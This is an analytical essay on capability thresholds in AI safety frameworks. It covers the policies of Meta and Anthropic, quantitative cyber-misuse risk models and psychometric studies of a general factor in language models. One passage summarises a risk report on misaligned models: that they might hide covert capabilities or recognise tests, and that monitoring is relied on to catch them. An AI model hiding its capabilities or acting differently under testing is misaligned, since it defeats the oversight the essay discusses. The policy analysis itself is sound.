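In February 2025, Meta (2025) put a conjunctive rule into its first safety framework. The framework listed catastrophic outcomes, "threat scenarios" that could lead to them, and the "enabling capabilities" a model would need for each scenario. Meta would first test whether "all of these enabling capabilities are present" at a sufficient level. If so, it would investigate whether the model could "uniquely enable" the scenario. If the model could, and Meta was unable to reduce the risk, Meta would rate the model Critical and stop developing it.

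Critics thought this rule would trigger too late. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) objected that a model could help with one important step and still not meet the threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) also judged that Meta had set its trigger for safeguards too high. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposed instead that regulators list example tasks for each risk level. A model that could do any one of these tasks, or an unlisted task of equal difficulty or consequence, would be at that level.

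Meta adopted its rule to avoid "over-ascribing risk" to a model because of one capability. Each scenario was an essential part of the path to a catastrophe, so a model that could not enable the scenario would leave a barrier in place. This is a good argument if the attackers depend on the model for every step, but it fails if they can do the missing step themselves, as the person helping the uneven model can.

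The critics also overlooked that, under the framework, Meta would rate a model High and not release it if the model gave "significant uplift" on key tasks without enabling a whole scenario. But Meta would do the closer investigation only if it found the full set of capabilities, so a model that lacked one of them might never have received it.

The requirement for all enabling capabilities no longer appears in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the company's first framework in April 2026. Meta now rates a model High if its deployment could "substantially contribute to" any threat scenario, meaning that it could be a material factor in that scenario. Meta still lists enabling capabilities and uses them to decide when to test further. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "more rigorous".

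The cyber tests illustrate the new rule. Meta first gives the model simple hacking puzzles in several categories, with ten attempts at each. If the model reaches a 75% success rate in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and holds back deployment until harder tests are complete. This bar is low because, if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a model could reach it with only about a 13% chance of success per attempt.

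The harder tests include breaking into a network of several machines and automating any one step that is currently a bottleneck for attackers. Here the new rule is close to what the critics wanted. However, Meta's example of a result that would confirm a High rating for this kind of attack is a realistic attack on a corporate network, completed from start to finish without setting off an alarm. A model that automates one bottleneck but can't finish the attack would pass the bottleneck test but fail this one. Under the general definition it should probably be rated High, since removing a bottleneck is a material contribution.

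When Meta lowered the threshold, it also softened the measures for models that cross it. The measure for Critical models changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for High models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The change for High models is smaller than it sounds, because the first framework already required Meta to reduce their risk to moderate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) counts Meta among the companies that weakened their pledges to pause, and recommends that Meta make its thresholds measurable.

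Dropping the requirement that a model have every capability was an improvement, since attackers bring their own skills. But "substantially contribute" is vague, and two careful assessors could disagree about whether a model that speeds up one step by a third contributes substantially.

### From test scores to expected harm

Quantitative risk models try to settle such questions by estimating how much harm a model would add. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine of them in a project led by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading state agencies. In each one, the expected harm per year is:

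number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

One model concerns ransomware attacks on small firms. Its baseline, without AI, is 10 criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt. A successful attack costs about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, because only about 30% of victims pay the ransom. The expected cost is therefore about $102 million a year.

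Murray and colleagues calculated an attack's chance of success from the steps it requires. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, and kept only those where failure would end the attack. They then multiplied the steps' chances of success, each estimated assuming the previous step had succeeded. Within a step, an attacker may need several techniques together or be able to choose between them. If two independent techniques work 30% and 40% of the time, an attacker who can try both succeeds 58% of the time, while one who must pick a single technique succeeds at most 40% of the time.

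To estimate the effect of AI, the team asked how each number would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for the small-firm ransomware risk model. Each expert had to give 50 estimates, so for the other eight risk models the team had a language model answer as five different experts.

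The simulated experts also made estimates for the ransomware model, assuming that attackers had the best AI of autumn 2025. Their most likely values for the success of nine steps ranged from 61% to 93%, and the product of these values is only about 11%. The weakest step was getting malicious code to run. Raising its value by ten percentage points would increase the product by 16%, while the same change to collecting files, already at 90%, would increase it by 11%. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) recommends using risk models to find such bottlenecks, so that evaluators know which capabilities to test.

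The estimates of total harm are very uncertain:

| AI available to attackers | Most likely harm per year | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Best of autumn 2025 | $103 million | $9 million to $1.75 billion |
| Solves every task in both benchmarks | $196 million | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The $103 million is not comparable with the $102 million for attacks without AI, because the first is the peak of a very lopsided distribution and the second is the product of single best guesses. The human experts also expected much larger increases than the simulated ones did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The row for autumn 2025 is also out of date. The Future of Life Institute reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of unknown software flaws and written working exploits for them without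 human guidance.

Even so, the method shows how a regulator could get a combination threshold without choosing weights by hand. The regulator would set a limit on expected harm and find every pair of results on the two benchmarks for which the estimated harm exceeds that limit. The human experts' estimates of total harm rose steadily as the tasks on either benchmark got harder. The pairs over any limit therefore form an upward-closed set, and the regulator could publish the set's minimal pairs as the threshold.

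But the ranking problem also arises within each benchmark. The risk models represent an AI model's result by the hardest task it can solve, which assumes that it can also solve all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that AI models may not solve tasks in the same order, in which case they have to approximate. If two AI models each solved a different half of the tasks, for example, their results would need some such adjustment before anyone could estimate their risk.

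These models also show a limit of thresholds based only on whether an AI can complete a path. In the scenario where criminals buy stolen passwords and use them to steal data, the AI of autumn 2025 did not improve the estimated chance of success, but the scenario had one of the two largest increases in the number of attacks. An AI model that doubles the number of attempts doubles the expected harm, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. A combination threshold for cybercrime should therefore cover the ability to run many attacks cheaply as well as the skills needed to complete one.

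According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), Righetti (2025) applied similar methods to biology, using historical studies, expert judgement and forecasting to turn capability test results into estimates of the likelihood and damage of bioterrorism. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) suggests uplift studies and reports of real incidents as possible inputs alongside benchmarks. Uplift studies seem better suited to finding out whether people can supply a missing step, because they test people and the model together.

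### Whether more capability always means more risk

An upward-closed threshold assumes that a model over the line stays over it as it gains capability. The strongest reason to doubt this is that defenders use AI too, for instance to find software flaws and fix them. If defenders gain more than attackers, a better model could reduce total harm. Because of this possibility, Meta has promised to study how a model affects attackers and defenders once it crosses the cyber threshold, and is considering giving defenders special access. Murray and colleagues left defenders' responses out of their first models because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster.

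A mediocre model might also make attackers less effective. In two of the nine cyber scenarios, espionage by leading state agencies and ransomware against large companies, the estimated harm was lower with the AI of autumn 2025 than with no AI. The simulated experts' rationale was that unreliable tools would slow attackers down and sometimes mislead them. This evidence is weak, partly because Murray and colleagues attribute some of the drop to the simulated experts' narrower range of possible outcomes, which cut off the rare, very costly attacks and so lowered the average. Skilled attackers can also stop using a tool that wastes their time.

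Such a dip would not necessarily spoil a threshold. Risk may fall and rise again at low levels of capability, as long as it never drops back below the limit once it has exceeded it. The simulated experts' estimates for small-firm ransomware are a bigger problem, because they sometimes fell as the benchmark tasks got harder. A regulator using them could find that a model exceeded the limit, became more capable and dropped below it again. The task descriptions may have distracted the language model, or the team may have put some tasks in the wrong order, so the regulator should check the estimates before concluding that the risk really fell.

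Some traits are plainly protective, such as recognising harmful requests or being honest. Meta sets separate requirements for a model's tendencies. For example, a model that reaches certain capability checkpoints should score at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour. This seems right, because a list that mixes protective traits with dangerous skills causes trouble for every kind of threshold:

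- A general score with positive weights would count honesty as a danger. With a negative weight, a model could offset better hacking with better honesty scores.
- A threshold in a single domain would impose safeguards on a model whose improved score came from a protective skill.
- A comparison with a reference model could exempt the more dangerous of the two. If recognising malicious requests were on the list, a new model that was worse at it would look safer. The EU's Code would then have to rely on its separate condition about tendencies and safeguards.
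- A combination threshold would need upper limits, such as "attack skill of at least 70 and protective skill below 60". The set would no longer be upward closed, so a list of minimal profiles could not describe it.

Taking protective traits off the list solves most of this, but not the problem of skills that help both attackers and defenders. For those skills, it is safer to apply the assumption to what attackers could do with unrestricted access to the model than to the total harm to society. Attackers can ignore any ability they have no use for, so an extra ability should not reduce what they can achieve. The company then considers the benefits to defenders when it decides who may use the model. A model that is excellent at finding software flaws would cross the capability threshold even if careful release would reduce cybercrime overall, and the company could respond by giving it to software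 maintainers first.

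## The case for judgement instead of fixed thresholds

Analysts can list an attack path only after they have thought of it. Any rule written in advance has the same weakness, because its writers must choose the skills, tests and cut-offs before they have seen the models. Supporters of case-by-case judgement conclude that a threshold should at most open an inquiry. Assessors would then weigh all the evidence about a particular model, including kinds nobody anticipated when writing the rule, and decide what safeguards the model needs. They could find models A and B dangerous for different reasons without having to rank them.

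A fixed threshold can be set at the wrong level, as one of Anthropic's early ones was. The company's first policy required stricter safeguards for models that could copy themselves and keep going without human help. By October 2024, Anthropic had decided that these abilities, at the levels it first had in mind, did not call for those safeguards. It turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing but does not automatically require stricter safeguards. In the same revision, it replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that preset tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

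### From safety levels to argued cases

Even after that revision, a model that crossed a threshold had to meet a preset standard of protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic had defined the lower safety levels in detail and left the higher ones largely blank, hoping to fill them in as it learned more.

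By early 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to tell whether its models had crossed a capability threshold. On 10 February it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but added that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the preset levels for future models. The policy still has capability thresholds in several domains, but it calls for a strong argument instead of a fixed list of controls when a model's abilities go beyond those that Anthropic's existing protections were built for.

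Anthropic now sets out its judgements in regular Risk Reports on its models. For each threat, a report has to cover what the models can do, how they tend to behave, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is an example of such a case. Its section on misaligned models rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some kinds of misalignment did occur. The section also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. An argument like this can be compensatory, since good monitoring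 can make up for doubts about a model's behaviour. But its writers have to defend that trade-off for the specific models being assessed, whereas an index sets the weights in advance.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic avoids preset tests mainly because it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) also reported that the old capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company applied the stricter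 safeguards as a precaution.

Another reason is competition. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore recommends the "strong argument" for safety to the whole industry, but does not promise to meet that standard regardless of what others do.

Ambiguous tests are a reason to replace preset levels with argument, but they don't justify giving up a promise to pause, because a company could promise to pause whenever it lacked a strong argument for safety. Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that meet its threshold for automated research. First, if it has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument for safety or no longer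 has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for safety, it will delay until its own protections at least match theirs.

### The objection that judgement weakens commitments

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that dropping the general pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They were less alarmed than some critics, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely and partly because a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if less careful competitors were catching up.

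Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure* reports that Chris Painter of METR warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company reasons its way past one small increase in danger after another. This objection applies to judgement itself, whereas a fixed threshold at least stays the same as models improve. The chain of reference models had a similar flaw, since each model was only slightly better than the last.

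Futurism reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered critics by saying it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models. Anthropic has also clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should, and it kept its existing protections. Its defence also concerns honesty, because under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to pause, which gave it a reason not to declare it. Williams and Freund accept much of this and prefer an open change to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept.

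This fairly answers the complaint about pausing, but it does little about Painter's worry. Weaker consequences make it easier to admit that a model is dangerous, and also easier to release it anyway. An outsider with the power to reject the company's reasoning could stop a slow drift, but outsiders have only part of that power. The policy requires external review only when a model meets the automated-research threshold and the public report leaves out important information, and people within Anthropic's own governance decide whether both conditions hold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review.

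Anthropic has nevertheless invited reviews that it was not required to seek, and some have been critical. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic did not use its power to veto or redact their review, but they worked only from the company's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight.

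Reviewers can challenge the reasoning in a written argument, which they can't do with a test score alone. But a reviewer who finds the argument weak can't make the company withdraw a model. Anthropic itself thinks it would be best for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough.

### Regulating developers instead of models

A third party with that power would need some way to choose the developers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes choosing them by company characteristics, such as annual spending on AI research and development, and suggests a figure like $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute has become a poorer guide to what a model can do, now that developers get much of a model's ability from computation after the initial training. They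 also argue that many risks depend on how a company behaves, including how it protects its secrets and uses unreleased models internally. A threshold on released models would miss much of this behaviour.

State laws already use a company's size, though they measure it by revenue. According to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the New York law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois also uses revenue to identify large frontier developers, but goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Both laws take effect at the start of 2027. An audit can cover how a whole company works, so it suits this approach better than a rule about single models.

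Under a test like this, we can know whether a developer has duties without deciding whether its model A is more capable than its model B. If the developer is large enough, the test covers both models, along with any it does not release.

But companies can be hard to rank too. Suppose one company has $600 million in revenue and spends $300 million on AI research, while another has $50 million in revenue and spends $2 billion on research. New York's revenue test would cover only the first, and a $1 billion spending test would cover only the second. Spending seems the better guide to danger, because a well-funded company can build a leading model before it has much revenue. The advantage of revenue is that companies already report it for other purposes.

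The definition of a frontier developer also relies on a model threshold. California's SB 53, which New York lawmakers used as a template, applies its $500 million revenue test only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A small company with a dangerous specialist model would not be covered. Even when a company is covered, someone still has to decide which of its models need months of testing and which safeguards each one needs. Regulating developers works well for general duties, such as reporting incidents or submitting to audits, but it can't replace judgements about particular models.

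### Sen on choosing without a complete ranking

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has long argued that an incomplete ordering is enough for many decisions. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which no other option beats. In the fable of Buridan's ass, a donkey starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. On Sen's reading, if the donkey can't rank the haystacks, neither is optimal, but both are maximal, and eating either is better than starving. Similarly, a regulator with time to investigate only one of A and B can reasonably choose either, but the lack of a ranking is not a good reason to investigate neither.

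Sen also showed how to get a partial ranking when people disagree about weights. His example in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (1970) is Nero playing the fiddle while Rome burned. We can conclude that the fire made Romans worse off overall without knowing exactly how Nero's pleasure compares with each citizen's suffering, because the conclusion holds for any remotely plausible comparison. In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen applied the same reasoning to living standards and recommended acting on the judgements that all reasonable weightings share and leaving the rest open.

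### A rule with three outcomes

A regulator can turn Sen's idea into a rule for capability thresholds. It chooses a range that includes all the weights a reasonable person might defend, then calculates each model's score across that range. A model is over the threshold if it reaches the cut-off score on every weighting in the range, and under the threshold if it falls short on every one. If the result depends on the weighting, the model's status is undecided and the case goes to an inquiry.

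This example uses the earlier cut-off of 58 and a weight on hacking anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on biology. Scores change linearly with the weight, so checking the two ends of the range is enough. The table includes the all-rounder D and the specialist E from earlier examples.

| Model (hacking, biology) | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.6 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (80, 40) | 56 | 64 | Undecided |
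| B (50, 65) | 59 | 56 | Undecided |
| C (85, 70) | 76 | 79 | Over |
| D (60, 60) | 60 | 60 | Over |
| E (82, 10) | 38.8 | 53.2 | Under |

Models A and B need an inquiry, but C does not, because people who disagree about the weights still agree about C. A reaches 58 only if hacking has a weight of at least 0.45, and B only if that weight is about 0.47 or less. At least one of them reaches 58 at every admissible weight, so a developer could not consistently use this index to argue that both are below 58.

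The wider the range of weights the regulator allows, the more is left to judgement. If it allows only equal weights, the rule is an ordinary scalar threshold, with A over, B under and nothing undecided. If it allows every weight from 0 to 1, a model is over the line only if both scores reach 58, and under it only if neither does. Models that meet the conjunctive rule (both scores reach 58) are then certainly over, and those that meet the disjunctive rule (at least one does) get at least an inquiry.

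A narrow range of admissible weightings can misclassify a model. Model E is better than A at hacking, but the rule puts it under the line without an inquiry because no admissible weighting gives hacking more than 0.6. That would be a mistake if hacking alone could cause a catastrophe. Model D may be wrongly placed over the line. Every admissible weighting puts it there, but they are all averages, and an analyst who thinks the harm requires an expert in one field might reject them all. The regulator could also admit other kinds of rule, such as a cut-off for hacking alone or the product of the steps in an attack. Fewer verdicts would then be automatic, but those that were would depend less on the assumption that one skill can make up for another.

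Models whose status is undecided also need a default level of safeguards while the inquiry runs. Anthropic's experience with biology suggests using the stricter safeguards, because a careful study can take longer than the time between model releases. A deadline would also help, because a model's status could otherwise stay undecided permanently.

### What to do with the undecided models

The philosopher Ruth Chang offers a different account of such cases in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). She argues that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal, in which case they are "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. If neither is more creative than the other, they are still not equally creative, since a slightly more creative Michelangelo would not be more creative than Mozart. A terrible painter is comparable with Mozart because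 he is clearly less creative, and he could be improved in tiny steps until he was close to Michelangelo. Chang thinks that no tiny step could make him incomparable with Mozart, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable.

Critics find the last step suspicious because it resembles the argument that removing one grain can never stop a heap from being a heap. The philosopher John Broome argues that hard cases arise because "better than" is vague. If he is right about A and B, a regulator might settle the matter by picking a weight, as legislators pick an age of adulthood. Chang thinks an arbitrary choice suits a borderline case but not a hard comparison, such as one between two careers, where she thinks people should keep looking for reasons.

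For safety decisions, Chang's advice seems better even if her theory is wrong, because there are usually more reasons to find. Two scores leave out who will have access to the model, how easily users can get round its refusals, and whether attackers already have the skill the model lacks. An inquiry can cover all of these, whereas more precise scores for A and B would not resolve the disagreement about weights.

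Earlier decisions can also settle later cases. A decision that A is over the line applies to any similarly safeguarded model that dominates A, and a decision that B is under it applies to any similarly safeguarded model that B dominates. A model at (75, 42) would still need its own inquiry, because neither decision covers it. Each published decision would leave the regulator fewer profiles to argue about and make it harder for a company to excuse a model more capable than one the company had already judged dangerous.

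## Does one general factor explain how models differ?

How often a regulator encounters incomparable models like A and B depends on how strongly different skills correlate across models. If a single factor explained nearly all the differences between models, such pairs would be rare and a general score would lose little information. For more than a century, psychologists have debated how well a single factor explains differences in people's abilities, and researchers now apply their methods to AI models.

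### The debate about human intelligence

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. He proposed that a single quantity, the general factor or *g*, affects performance on every test, and that each test also measures something specific to it. Many later studies confirmed the pattern. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. (A correlation of 1 means that scores on two tests rise together in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no such relation.) The general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in human test scores, the standard measure of how widely they spread.

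*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the objections to Spearman's theory. In 1938 Louis Thurstone argued that a single factor hides separate abilities, such as skill with words, numbers and shapes. Correlations alone can't settle this dispute. Suppose two verbal tests correlate at 0.8, two spatial tests do the same, and every verbal test correlates with every spatial test at 0.4. An analyst can reproduce these correlations exactly with either a general factor and a second factor that contrasts verbal with spatial skill, or a verbal ability and a spatial ability that correlate at 0.5. Many psychologists now use a hierarchy, with *g* at the top, a handful of broad abilities below it and many narrow ones at the bottom.

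Godfrey Thomson made a more damaging objection in 1916, when he proved that a general factor can appear even if no general ability exists. If the mind had 1,000 small, independent processes and every test used a random half of them, any two tests would share about 250 of their 500 processes, so their scores would correlate at about 0.5. Across ten such tests, the largest component would account for about 55% of the variance, although a typical process would affect only about five of the tests.

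Thomson's result also holds when some tests use more processes than others. If one test uses a fraction *p* of the processes and another uses a fraction *q*, their correlation is about √*p* × √*q*. Spearman's theory also predicts that each correlation is a product of two numbers, one for each test, so the two theories can fit the same table of correlations equally well.

More recent theories explain the correlations in other ways. Under mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, abilities that start out independent help each other grow. A child who reads well, for example, can learn more mathematics from books. Under process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, many different tests depend on a few general-purpose processes, such as controlling attention. A weakness in one of these processes lowers a person's scores on many tests,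 but none of the processes is a general intelligence.

### A summary or a cause

These theories separate two meanings of *g*. Krakauer uses "psychometric *g*" for a number that summarizes how scores on different tests correlate, and "psychological *g*" for a real capacity that causes people to be better or worse at everything. The evidence for psychometric *g* is very strong, but Thomson's proof shows that this evidence does not establish psychological *g*.

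A capability threshold can use a general score that only summarizes how models differ, as long as models that score higher continue to be better at dangerous tasks. A regulator can then sort models by a cut-off on that score without knowing why higher-scoring models are better at those tasks.

The reason skills go together matters when a new kind of model arrives. If one capacity drove every skill, a developer could hardly improve a model's general ability without also improving its hacking, so the general score would remain a good guide. But if skills go together only because developers have trained for all of them, a developer can raise or lower one separately. Filtering cyberattack material out of the training data leaves a model worse at hacking than its general score suggests. It is more dangerous for a regulator to miss the opposite case, such as a model that is better at biology than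 its score suggests because its developer trained it heavily on biology.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators of AI don't need to assume that a hidden intelligence causes a model's scores. They define a model's generality as its expected performance across a range of tasks. They also warn against relying on the average alone, because two models with the same average may differ in where they fail, one only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They recommend looking at how a model's success declines as tasks get harder. This would distinguish those two models, but it wouldn't help much with A and B, which differ in the subjects they are good at.

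### How much one factor explains in AI models

Studies of AI treat models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Some use principal component analysis, which divides up all the variance in the scores and is the method behind the formula proposed to the Joint Research Centre. Others use factor analysis, which first sets aside the variance peculiar to each test. Researchers report a factor's share of either the total variance or only the variance the tests have in common, so their percentages are not always comparable.

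The first study of this kind did not find one dominant factor. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and settled on three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few models. The tasks still correlated at 0.56 on average, and the three factors correlated with each other at 0.22 to 0.51, so another analyst could have added a general factor above the three, as psychologists did with Thurstone's abilities.

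Burnell and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions tended to do better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and worse on language modelling (−0.50), which suggests that training can affect different skills in opposite directions.

Ilić and Gignac studied far more models. They began with 3,862 from a public repository, many of them slight variations on one another, and removed near-copies until 591 remained. The average correlation between the 12 tests was 0.73. They found a general factor and a smaller factor for knowledge, reading and writing.

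*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single factor in the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. The scores came from a leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of the same leaderboard, so the two results don't independently confirm each other. Zhu's main sample has 96 configurations, each a model at one setting, so a few models appear more than once.

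*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses the largest sample, with 4,395 open models and 19 sets of tasks ranging from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors with 33%, 31% and 17% |
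| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% for the general factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% for the only factor |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the shared variance for the largest factor |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% for the first component |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% for the first component |

Most of these shares are well above the 40% to 50% that *g* accounts for in people, as is the 69% in the Joint Research Centre table.

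### Why the shares vary so much

The size of the factor depends partly on which tests researchers include. Krakauer's 90% comes from five text-based benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. Epoch AI used a wider mix that also included video, computer use and games, and its first component accounted for about half of the variance. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models tasks based on human cognitive tests, and its first component accounted for 39%. Unreliable tests can also lower this share, but they are probably not the main reason for the 39%, since nearly all of the *CogBattery* tests gave consistent results.

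One unusual test can show how much familiar benchmarks leave out. Haznitrama and colleagues gave leading models visual puzzles that required finding the missing piece of a pattern. Scores on the multiple-choice version with images had almost no correlation (0.09) with average scores on 11 standard benchmarks, though the comparison included at most ten models.

The share of variance that the first component explains also depends on whether each "test" is a whole benchmark or a single task. *BenchScope* (2026) analyzed individual tasks in BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and found that the first component explained only 16.5% of the variance. Averaging many tasks into one score cancels much of the variation specific to each task, so studies of whole benchmarks find a stronger general factor. The benchmark average is a weaker guide to whether a model can do the one particular task an attacker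 may need.

The scale of the scores can matter as much as the choice of tests. Kearns suspected that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for model size, since larger models do better at almost everything. He refitted the data with model size included and the scores rescaled to follow a logistic curve. Instead of one dominant factor at 72%, he found three factors at 41%, 36% and 14%. The rescaling seems to have caused the change, because rescaling the scores without including model size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%). Whether one factor dominates can therefore depend on how far apart the scale places high and low scores, which is hard to settle, as the dispute about equal units showed.

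### Old and new models in one sample

Most of these studies mix models released years apart, which makes the general factor look stronger. Suppose two early models score (20, 30) and (30, 20) on hacking and biology, and two later ones score (70, 80) and (80, 70). Within each generation, the model that is better at one skill is worse at the other, so the correlation is −1. Across all four models, the correlation is 0.92 and the first component explains 96% of the variance. That high percentage does not show that the skills are practically the same, and the two models in each generation still cannot be ranked against each other.

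Let *w* be the correlation between two skills among models of the same period, and let *v* be the variance due to progress between periods divided by the variance within a period. If progress raises both skills equally, the correlation for models from all periods pooled together is (*w* + *v*)/(1 + *v*). When *w* is 0.43 and *v* is 2.2, the pooled correlation is 0.82.

Those two correlations come from Krakauer, who found an average of 0.82 across eight benchmarks in the full data but only 0.43 among the most recent models. He divided the models into four periods and analysed four benchmarks in each:

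| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first all built larger models and trained them on more data, so all skills improved together. They later specialised, for instance in models that reason at length before answering.

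The last row covers only four models, which is too few to support this. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models to destroy any real correlation, the first component still accounted for more than 64% of the variance in about one shuffle in 20. With four models, chance would produce such a figure more often. For a single pair of tests, a correlation of 0.43 among four models is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.9 and 0.98. Krakauer treats the two-factor split as a description, not a confirmed result.

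The fall from 92% to 80% is based on more models, but still only eight and seven. Noise might also explain it. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, the differences between their scores shrink and noise makes up a larger share of those differences, which lowers the correlations even if no model has specialised.

Removing the time trend from the whole sample gives firmer evidence. Krakauer fitted a straight line to scores by release date and subtracted the predicted value from each model's score. The first component's share of the variance on the five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. The time trend had therefore inflated the general factor, but most of the factor remained after the trend was removed.

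Zhu made a similar adjustment to the newer data for release date, which accounted for about half of the variation in the dominant factor. The adjustment cut that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a small rise to a fall of 33 points. When Zhu kept only one setting per model, the drop was 24 points.

These adjustments can go too far for some purposes, since newer models are more capable. A threshold that only has to separate the models of 2023 from those of 2026 can use the trend, but few people need a threshold for that comparison. The difficult cases are models released within months of each other with similar overall strength, and for these the relevant correlation is the one among current leading models.

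### Trade-offs that come from arithmetic

Krakauer also argues that skills trade off against each other once the general factor is removed. After he subtracted the first component, seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24.

But the calculation would produce an average close to that whether or not the skills compete. When the first component weights five tests almost equally, what remains of a model's five scores after that component is removed must add up to nearly zero, so if one remainder is positive, others have to be negative. If the remainders have equal spreads, their average correlation is about −1/4. When Krakauer removed the time trend instead, all ten correlations stayed positive.

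Competition mathematics correlated positively with graduate-level science (0.59), as did school arithmetic with programming (0.53), but school arithmetic and graduate-level science had a strong negative correlation (−0.80). Models of similar general strength therefore seem to differ in whether they are better at hard reasoning or at routine execution.

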